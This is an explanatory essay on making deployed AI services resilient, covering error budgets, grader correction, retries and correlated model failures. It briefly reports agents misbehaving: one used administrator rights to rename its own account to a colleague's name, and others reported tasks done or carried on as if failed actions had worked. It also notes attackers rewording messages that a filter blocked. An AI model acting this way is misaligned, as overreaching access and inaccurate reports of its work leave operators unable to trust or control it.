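# Resilience engineering for deployed AI systems: limiting, reversing and learning from failures that cannot be fully prevented

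## What resilience means for an AI system in service

An AI system in service is a trained model and the software around it, used to answer requests or carry out tasks for users. The operator, the company or team that runs the system, can test it before release and fix many of the problems found, but some failures will still reach users. Resilience is the system's ability to keep doing its essential work when something fails, or to resume that work afterward. To build resilience, the operator plans how to limit damage and recover, and learns from each incident.

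Operators can draw on site reliability engineering (SRE) and resilience engineering. SRE, which began at Google in 2003, is the practice of running software services to a stated level of reliability, planning for failure as well as trying to prevent it. Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research, dating from the early 2000s, that studies how hospitals, flight crews and other complex organisations cope with events they did not plan for. Distinguishing faults from failures is useful in both fields. A fault, which may be inside or outside the system, can cause a failure, meaning wrong behaviour observable by a user or another system. For example, an expired security certificate is a fault that can cause a web page to fail to load. Some faults remain in a system for years without causing a failure.

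### Why prevention is incomplete

A chat assistant accepts any text, so testers cannot try every kind of input as they can with the fixed number of boxes on a tax form. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Real prompts are often much longer, and many include documents that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

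An engineer cannot work out a model's behaviour by reading its code, because most of that behaviour comes from training. An ordinary program has lines of code that handle refunds, for example, but there are no such lines in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the output. Unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, therefore cover the software around a model much better than the model itself.

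A large test suite can pass while users receive wrong output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that Wu runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automated checks. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu studied only incidents with such a silent phase, in a single system, so the figures do not show what share of all failures the tests missed.

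Chance enters as well. Given the text so far, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ, the usual formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the top-scoring tokens. Sampling code draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the second would come up 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2% of the time at 0.5. An answer of several hundred tokens is several hundred such draws. The same prompt can therefore yield acceptable answers a thousand times and then a bad response, meaning an output that breaks the operator's written standard, whether or not the software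 reported an error. One of Wu's incidents came about in this way: a program read the model's output by line position, three lines to an item, and the model occasionally left a line out.

An evaluation tests only a small sample of the exchanges a system could have. Suppose each response has the same small probability p of being bad. The chance that n test responses contain no bad one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% for any p below about 3/n. So 10,000 clean test responses are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.03%, or 3,000 bad responses a day for a service with 10 million daily requests. This bound assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will send.

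In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a chosen behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. These forecasts are useful, but they cover only behaviours that an evaluator has named in advance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites several newer methods for estimating rare behaviour, and the finding that direct testing in realistic conversations still has limited resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

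### The premise of site reliability engineering

SRE practitioners accept some failure from the outset. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's book on SRE, argues that 100% is "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as the exceptions. One reason is that users cannot tell a perfect service from one that is available 99.999% of the time. They depend on a laptop, a home network, an internet provider and a power grid to reach the service, and these together fail far more often than 0.001% of the time.

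Extra reliability is also expensive. According to Google's chapter *Embracing Risk*, one more increment may cost 100 times as much as the last, and the engineers who work on it are not building anything else. Google therefore treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them, and its developers can use that allowance, called the error budget, to release new features faster.

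Once some failure is acceptable, speed of repair matters as much as prevention. A service's availability, the share of time it works, is MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 720 hours between failures and takes four hours to repair is available 99.45% of the time. Cutting the repair to 24 minutes raises this to 99.94%, the same gain as making failures ten times rarer. Speeding up repair often takes less effort than preventing failures. Google found that written instructions prepared in advance made repair about three times faster than improvising. It also found that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system, and operators can release many such changes gradually and reverse them.

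The cost argument for this premise carries over to AI, but the argument about what users notice depends on the kind of failure. A missing answer looks much like a dropped connection, but an unreliable home network does not hide a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine. Google's engineers had faced a version of this problem before language models. *Embracing Risk* contrasts a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else, and recommends taking the whole service down in the second case while engineers work on it.

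Yury Niño, a Google engineer, distinguishes reliability from safety in her slides *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026). A system is reliable if it meets its functional and performance requirements over time, and safe if it causes no losses. In one of her proposed tests, a bank customer tells an AI assistant, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop." The assistant should treat this as information. If it buys the laptop, the customer loses $2,000, even though every component may have reported success.

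### What resilience engineering adds

Researchers in resilience engineering have written less about targets than about events that plans do not cover. Hollnagel's *Resilience Engineering* traces how the field's definition of resilience widened. In 2006 it meant the ability to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 it meant the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance to sustain required operations in both expected and unexpected conditions. It consists of the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. The book chapter *RAG* (Resilience Analysis Grid) argues that resilience is something a system does, so counting accidents or incidents cannot measure it. This is in some tension with SRE, since a service that stayed within its target all year may have coped well with trouble or may have met very little.

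*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes four meanings of the word: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds the system's limits, and designs that stay adaptable over the long run. Woods's own work concentrates on stretching, which he calls graceful extensibility. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance once events exceed what the system can handle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) proposes monitoring how close a system is to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up its capacity to respond. Suppose an AI service passes doubtful answers to a team that can review 200 a day. The arrangement looks sound on an ordinary day with 150, but a fault that produces 2,000 in a day saturates the team, and the operator loses the safeguard when it is needed.

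The physician Richard Cook reached similar views from the study of patient safety. *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that complex systems always contain flaws and run in a partly broken state because backups and people compensate for them. A catastrophe happens when several small failures combine, none of them sufficient alone, so Cook rejects the search for a single root cause. He sees safety as a property of the whole system rather than of any one component. Engineers who ran websites recognised the description. A post of the same name on the operations blog Kitchen Soap (2009) called Cook's paper required reading for anyone in the industry, and Woods later observed that operators of critical digital services had come to "embrace" small failures, even in important periods, because they could learn from them.

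Cook argues from experience, and Woods relies mainly on case studies. Unlike SRE, neither gives operators a numerical target. Their work is useful for AI mainly because it directs attention to the software and people around the model, and to flaws that have not yet caused harm.

### The parts of a deployed AI service

A deployed AI service has at least seven parts that can fail or change separately, though users tend to speak of it as one thing, "the model."

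| Part | What it does | How it can go wrong while the rest stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input text into token probabilities | The provider puts a new model behind an old name |
| System prompt | Gives the model the operator's standing instructions | An edit meant for one subject alters answers on another |
| Sampling and serving code | Runs the weights on hardware and draws the tokens | An optimisation distorts the probabilities |
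| Request router | Sends each request to a server or model | Requests reach servers with the wrong configuration |
| Retrieval index | Finds documents to add to the prompt | The documents go out of date |
| Memory | Carries notes over from earlier steps or conversations | A false note survives into later work |
| Tools | Let the model query or change other systems | Another company alters its interface |

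In August and September 2025, three faults in the serving code and the router affected Anthropic's Claude models at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai characters in the replies. A latent bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. InfoQ (2025) reports that the third fault, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic attributed the complaints to infrastructure bugs alone.

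Other parts fail less visibly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) compiles 50 incidents, including one in which a retrieval index served outdated guidance on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, for 2,880 hours before anyone noticed. That is exactly 120 days, and most of the longer detection times in the published sample are similarly round, so they are probably estimates. In Wu's system, old alert messages stayed in the chat history, and a model later made false statements to the user based on them.

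Tools matter most in agents, where a model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools that can change other systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for 81 turns until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back.

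### Six assumptions behind SRE methods

The methods of SRE grew up around conventional software, and they depend on six assumptions about how faults and failures behave there.

1. A failure produces a visible signal. A crashed server returns an error code, and a monitor alerts an engineer.
2. The same input reproduces the failure. An engineer replays the request that crashed the program, and it crashes again.
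3. A good earlier state exists and the operator can restore it. The team reinstalls last week's version, and the service works as it did last week.
4. Copies fail independently. A disk dies in one server, and the servers beside it keep answering.
5. Effects stay within state the operator controls. A faulty job writes wrong totals to the company's own database, and a backup puts them right.
6. The fault does not adapt to the response. After a restart, a memory leak fills the memory again in the same way as before.

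Conventional software does not always satisfy them either. Cloud engineers have long known of "gray failures", in which a component degrades while its monitors show it as healthy. AI systems strain all six, some more than others. Almost any language model strains the first, because a bad response can be as fluent as a good one. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved a web error page instead of news items. The model wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest.

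Whether the other assumptions hold depends more on the design. Random sampling weakens the second. An operator that holds its own weights can satisfy the third more easily than one that rents a model and cannot keep the old version. Servers running the same weights share the model's errors, even though their disks are separate. The last two assumptions mostly hold for a tool that summarises a company's own reports on a screen. Both are doubtful for an agent that can send payments and reads email from strangers, because money may leave the operator's control and an attacker can reword a message that a filter has blocked.

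## Setting failure targets for outputs that vary

An operator that accepts some failure has to specify how much. In SRE, operators do this with a service level objective (SLO), a target for a measured quality of service over a set period. For example, a target of 99.9% acceptable responses over 28 days leaves an error budget of 0.1%. For conventional software, checking an SLO mostly means counting failures, because the software reports many of them itself. With a language model, the operator must first define failure and then find a reliable way to recognise it.

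### What error codes leave out

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in the company's second book on site reliability engineering, recommends measuring a service by the proportion of events that are good. Its worked example is a mobile game, where a request counts as good unless the server returns a code in the 500s, which indicates a server error. Over four weeks the game received 3,663,253 requests, and 97.123% of them were good.

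When an AI assistant invents a refund policy, uptime, error rate and speed can all stay within target, because the system still returns a success code on time. An agent can also change the wrong record and then report that the job is done. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and compared the final state of the databases with the state each task required. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid tool calls. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent's change went through but left the records wrong. An operator who read only the agent's last message, or checked only that its tool calls ran, could miss these failures.

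Google describes two ways to measure correctness. Engineers can feed the system inputs with known correct outputs, or they can sample real inputs and use a separate method, usually one that takes more resources, to find the correct outputs. Both methods can be applied to AI. Running prompts with known answers every hour will catch a broken retrieval index, but these prompts cover only the cases their writer thought of. Judging a sample of real responses comes closer to measuring what users see, but it requires a grader (a person, program or model) to decide whether each response is bad.

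### Writing the standard and the targets

A standard such as "answers should be helpful" is too vague for graders to apply consistently. A retailer might instead define a bad response as one that states a price, date or policy that differs from the shop's current records, or that declines a request the shop's rules allow. Without the second condition, an assistant could meet the standard by refusing every request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed way of accounting for the costs and benefits of deployed language models, note that declining costs the operator little and leaves the unfinished work with the user. Two people should independently label the same few hundred responses. Where they disagree, the standard probably needs another sentence.

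The right grader depends on the clause. A program can compare a quoted price with the database exactly and with little compute. A model can check whether replies contradict a policy document, and can cover far more of them than people could read. People settle disputed cases and check the other graders. Even a fixed answer key can be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, a customer service simulation, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

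A single target for all bad responses would count a clumsy sentence and a wrong refund as equal. The operator can avoid this by setting an SLO for each class of severity. For the retailer's assistant, they might look like this:

| Class | Example | Acceptable over 28 days | When the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A clumsy or needlessly long reply | 99% | The team fixes the causes in its normal work |
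| Moderate | A wrong delivery date | 99.9% | The team stops other changes, and staff answer delivery questions |
| Costly | A refund of the wrong amount | 99.99% | A person approves every refund |
| Severe | One customer's address in another's chat | No budget | The team switches the feature off at the first confirmed case |

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that a service contract for agents should also state how much uncertainty is tolerable, how to measure validation coverage, and how much costs may grow when an agent retries, branches or delegates work.

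Operators can check their failure targets and graders against user complaints. Google compares the error budget lost each day with the number of support tickets, and its example includes a day with 40 tickets and no lost budget. On an AI service, a day like that suggests that users are seeing problems the grader misses.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the retailer's service gives 1,000,000 responses a day. A 99.9% target allows 1,000 bad responses a day, or 28,000 over four weeks. Suppose also that the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, and that the grader flags 90% of bad responses (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of good ones (its specificity). Each day it would flag 900 of the 1,000 bad responses and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags would be correct. A dashboard of raw flags would show a failure rate of 1.089%, almost eleven times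 the true rate, and the four-week budget would appear to run out on the third day.

The operator can correct for this. If p is the true share of bad responses and q the share that the grader flags, then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

because every flag falls on either a bad response or a good one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for p:

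p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the retailer's numbers, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade other models, and shows that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. The retailer's uncorrected figure is too high when the true failure rate is below about 9%, and too low when it is above that.

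The correction depends on the grader's error rates, which the operator estimates from responses that people have labelled. When failures are rare, small errors in these estimates can badly distort the result. If the grader passes 98.9% of good responses but the operator believes it passes 99%, the formula gives 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it actually passes 99.1%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. In one of their settings, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled examples to obtain a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is enough to distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 80%, but far too imprecise for a 99.9% target. By their variance formula, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 190,000 good responses with human labels. Having people label a random sample, without using the grader, would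 achieve the same precision with about 15,000 responses.

Published calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8% with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That error may be acceptable when measuring something common, but it is 18 times the failure rate that the retailer wants to measure.

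The formula also requires a grader that flags bad responses more often than good ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two rates are close, the denominator is near zero and the estimate becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration on another model assumes the grader has the same error rates on both. The operator should therefore recalibrate after changing the model, since the grader may miss the new model's mistakes if they are more fluently written than the old model's.

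Using the grader to select responses for people to check requires less human review. If people check 1,000 of the day's 10,890 flags, they will find about 83 real failures, which implies about 900 among all the flags, give or take 20%. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 accounts for the failures it missed and gives the full 1,000. The estimate no longer depends on specificity, because people have removed the false alarms, but it still depends on sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, the operator needs bad responses found without the grader, for example from complaints or from a random sample that people have read.

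### How much a clean test proves

Testing before launch may produce no failures. The operator can then use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence after n independent trials without a failure. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. After 30,000 such trials, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At a million responses a day, that could still mean up to 100 failures daily. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises to about 1 in 9,000.

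Independent trials are hard to get. Suppose the 30,000 trials were 300 prompts, each run 100 times. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the operator has in effect run only 300 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 1 in 100. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, shows how strong this effect can be. In one class of tasks, GPT-6 Astra got each task either right on all three attempts or wrong on all three, so the second and third attempts added no information. In another class, 11 of the 13 agents never succeeded on all three attempts at a task, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

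Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs, with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points. If the runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.47 points, so the 10,140 runs gave an estimate about as precise as 610 independent runs would have.

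Repeating a prompt also reveals little about how a system handles other wordings of the same request. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found that agents completed 96.9% of tasks as first worded, but 88.1% when the requests were reworded and included distracting details. The test had only 20 tasks and used models that are now old. Even so, an operator who can run 30,000 trials will usually learn more from 30,000 different prompts drawn from real traffic than from repeating a few hundred.

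### Long tasks and repeated tasks

If an agent needs 50 steps to complete a task and each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent can fail on no more than about one step in 5,000. The operator should therefore set the SLO on completed tasks, since many tasks can fail even when the success rate for single steps is high.

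This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that any failed step ruins the task. Real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. Some notice a mistake and repair it, while in other runs a small early deviation spoils everything that follows. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, describes this pattern as an error cascade. Recovery seems to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues attributed about 80% of failures, on average, to trouble with tools, in which the agent did not recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

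Users who need the same task done many times care whether an agent succeeds every time, which average success does not measure. *tau-bench* introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. (pass@k is the probability of at least one success.) The table lists tau-bench's original result for GPT-4o, as cited in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a result from *LOGIGEN* on the successor benchmark, tau²-bench, and three results from Li and colleagues. Its last column shows what pass^k would be if every attempt at every task had the same, independent chance of success.

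| Model and test | Average success | k | Success on all k | If attempts were alike and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tau-bench retail | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| LOGIGEN-32B, tau²-bench retail | 81.6% | 4 | 56.1% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 66.50% | 20 | 47.53% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 57.37% | 20 | 17.60% | below 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 51.70% | 20 | 10.93% | below 0.01% |

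Every model's pass^20, the chance that it succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task, is lower than its average success rate but far higher than it would be if the attempts were independent. This is because some tasks are harder for a model than others. An agent that always succeeds on one task and never on another has an average of 50%, and its pass^20 is also 50%. Similarly, when a service meets a 99.9% average, most of its failures may fall on a small group of customers whose requests fail every time.

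Retries help some of these models more than others. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.35% of the tasks, but retries are useful to an operator only if a checker can identify the successful attempt and the failed ones have done no damage. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They found that overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

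The average success rate is the natural measure to use in an SLO for one-off requests from many users. For a monthly payroll run, a better measure is pass^12, the chance that all 12 runs in a year succeed. If each run succeeds 99% of the time, independently, pass^12 is 89%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that pass^k is itself an aggregate and can hide individual tasks that have become less reliable. This matters when an operator compares two versions before a release.

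### When the budget is spent

The operator should decide in advance how to respond when a service exceeds its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs once a service's errors over the past four weeks exceed its budget. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem, a written account of what happened and what will change. The team must also switch to reliability work if misclassified errors have hidden a missed target. In an AI service, that rule would cover failed outputs that the grader wrongly passed.

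Blocking releases is normally a late step. Google Cloud describes a service whose steady background errors use half its budget. Automated alerts go to the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they cannot keep the service within its target on their own. The engineers block releases if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Developers keep writing features while releases are blocked, and Google Cloud (2018) reports that when releases resume, the accumulated changes tend to cause a series of broken releases.

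A freeze on changes makes sense when changes cause most outages. But a bad-response rate can rise even when the operator changes nothing, such as when the provider of a rented model updates it or customers start asking about a product that the documents do not cover. The policy therefore also needs actions that reduce exposure. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, counts the budget in decisions and ties the agent's autonomy to the amount left. An agent might issue refunds of up to $100 while more than half the budget remains and up to $20 below that, and only draft refunds for approval once the budget is gone. These approvals take staff time just when failures are frequent. They also conflict with the framework's aim of reducing manual oversight.

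Chance variation should not trigger any of this. If people read 1,000 random responses a day and the true rate of bad responses is 0.1%, they will find none on 37% of days. Over four weeks they should find 28, give or take 10. The four-week count can justify stopping releases, but a single day's count can do so only if it is very high.

### Failures that should have no budget

A budget suits failures that the operator can correct or pay for, such as a wrong delivery date. It does not suit failures such as showing one user's private contacts to another, an example from Google. To separate the two kinds, Abbas and colleagues ask whether the harm has a defensible price, counting damage to everyone affected and not only the operator's liability. They treat harm to people who never accepted the risk as severe by default. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall reliability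 score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well on average.

People disagree about whether severe harm should have a numerical target. Supporters argue that no operator can guarantee zero severe failures, so a service with no stated limit still has some rate of them, which nobody has had to defend. With a stated number, engineers know how much protection to build, and outsiders can challenge the target. Rabanser and colleagues cite an example from aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Abbas and colleagues also favour numbers, as caps on the probability of each severe failure that no gain elsewhere can offset. They want the caps to hold for every affected group as well as on average, and they do not want the operator to set them alone, since looser caps make more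 deployments look acceptable.

The main argument against a numerical limit is that nobody can check whether a system meets it. By the rule of three, verifying a limit of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million independent trials without a failure, and a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would raise 300,000 false alarms. Aviation engineers avoid the three billion test hours they would otherwise need by relying on parts with known failure rates and on independent backups, but language models offer nothing comparable. A small limit can also mislead, because at a million responses a day, 1 in 10 million still means a leak every ten days on average. And once a limit exists, a team under pressure may come to see the unused part of it as room for more failures.

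The objection about checking is strong, but it applies more to claiming that a target has been met than to designing for one. An operator can use a target to decide how many safeguards to build without treating failures within it as acceptable. The retailer might design for fewer than one leak in 10 million responses and would still switch off the feature after the first confirmed leak.

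## Building fallbacks, and why copies of a model fail together

When part of a service fails, the operator has six main options. Several involve a fallback, which is a simpler or different service that takes over from the main one. The table lists the options roughly from least to most drastic. Operators normally work down the list, but a severe failure, such as one customer's address appearing in another's chat, justifies going straight to the last option.

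| Choice | Trigger | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A timeout or a temporary error | Delay and extra load | Several layers of software retry the same call |
| Another copy | One server crashes or slows down | More load on the remaining servers | A request that crashes servers goes to each one in turn |
| Another model or provider | The main model is offline or fails a quality check | A second prompt and set of tests to maintain | The operator assumes that the two models make different mistakes |
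| Reduced service | Overload, or no model that works well enough | Users get less | Nobody has run the reduced version for months |
| Handover to a person | A case that software cannot settle safely | Staff time and waiting | The team is big enough only for an average day |
| Stop | Carrying on would do more harm than stopping | No service | The system stops in a harmful position |

### Retries and timeouts

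Retrying works well when failures are brief and unrelated. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, one retry raises success to 99.99%, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*. This assumes the two attempts fail independently. If half of the failures come from requests that fail every time, one retry raises success only to about 99.5%, and more retries add almost nothing. Language model failures often recur on every attempt at the same request, as GPT-6 Astra's did on some DMAIC-Bench tasks.

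Software usually treats a call as failed if no response arrives within a set time, called a timeout. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* illustrates the danger of a long timeout with a service that has 1,000 threads, each able to handle one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and normally finishes each in a tenth of a second. If 5% of requests hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hung requests need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests fail. With a one-second timeout, the hung requests would need only 50 threads.

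A good answer from a language model may take two seconds or two minutes, so no single time limit suits every answer. The operator can instead limit the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones. When a request passes through several services, each should receive only the time that is left, so that servers don't keep preparing answers nobody is waiting for. If the limit is 30 seconds and the first service uses seven, the next gets 23.

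Retries also add load when a service can least handle it. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients send again a second later on top of the next 10,100, so it rejects 200, and then 300. Clients can slow this growth by waiting longer after each attempt, for example one, two and then four seconds, with some random variation so that they do not all retry at once.

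Calls multiply when several layers retry. If an application, a gateway and a client library each make three attempts, one click can produce 27 calls. DZone, a site for software developers, describes such a case from experience. Each team had considered only its own layer, where three attempts seemed reasonable. An agent adds another layer, because the model may also call a failed tool again. A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that reaches a usage limit and keeps retrying until it has used up the user's whole allowance. The post recommends a limit of two or three retries for the entire stack, all made by one layer. The limit should be in code outside the model, since a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

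Operators can also cap retries across all requests. One suggestion, in slides from a USENIX conference, is to keep retries to at most 10% of outgoing requests. During a complete outage, load would then rise by about 11%, whereas making three attempts per request would triple it. None of these limits makes it safe to repeat an action such as a payment, which may have gone through before the timeout.

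### Circuit breakers and separate traffic

A circuit breaker is code that stops calls to a failing service. It counts recent failures, and when they reach a set limit it "opens", and new calls fail at once or go to the fallback. After a pause it lets a trial call through, and if that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Users no longer wait for calls that will probably fail, and the service has time to recover.

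Ordinary circuit breakers count error codes and timeouts, so they don't react when a model returns fluent wrong answers. The operator can have the breaker count a grader's flags as well, but this can cause false alarms. The retailer's grader from the previous section flags 1.089% of a million daily responses when nothing unusual is happening. If the breaker opens at five flags in a block of 100 responses, it will open by chance about 50 times a day. If it opens at ten flags, false alarms occur less than once a year, and the breaker still opens in about half of the blocks during a fault that spoils 10% of responses. During a fault that spoils 2%, it opens in fewer than one block in a thousand, so detecting smaller faults requires counting flags over longer periods.

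Separating traffic limits how many users a fault can reach. Google suggests letting any one client occupy at most 25% of a server's threads. An operator could also divide its users among ten groups of servers, each with its own queue and usage limits. A request that crashes servers, or a customer whose agents flood the service, would then affect about a tenth of users.

This does not limit the damage from a fault that all ten groups share, and groups with the same weights, system prompt and documents can share many faults. If the retrieval index holds outdated banking rules, every group will give outdated answers.

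### Two models and one cause

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for several components failing together because they share a cause. If two models each fail on 5% of requests and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of requests. Falling back from one to the other would then handle 95% of the requests that the first model fails on.

Now suppose that half of each model's failures share a cause, which makes both fail on 2.5% of requests. On the remaining 97.5%, each fails independently at a rate of 0.025 / 0.975, or about 2.56%. The chance that both fail is

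0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256² ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent failures. The fallback now rescues only about half of the failures. A third model affected by the same cause would still leave 2.5% of requests with no good answer.

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and a voter accepts the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

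The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would lead us to expect about 126 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

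Avizienis, who co-invented N-version programming, and his former students disputed the result, arguing that better development practices could make failures independent. Knight and Leveson, who had tested a single small program, concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not reject the method altogether.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 such failures were expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing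 them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members failed on the same ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a broader study of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

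### How far the errors of different models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and their errors were again correlated. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

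These percentages matter to an operator who runs two models and trusts any answer on which they agree. When both models are wrong, they will often agree, and the operator will miss the error. The percentages do not measure how often two models fail on the same request, so they cannot replace the "half" in the calculation above.

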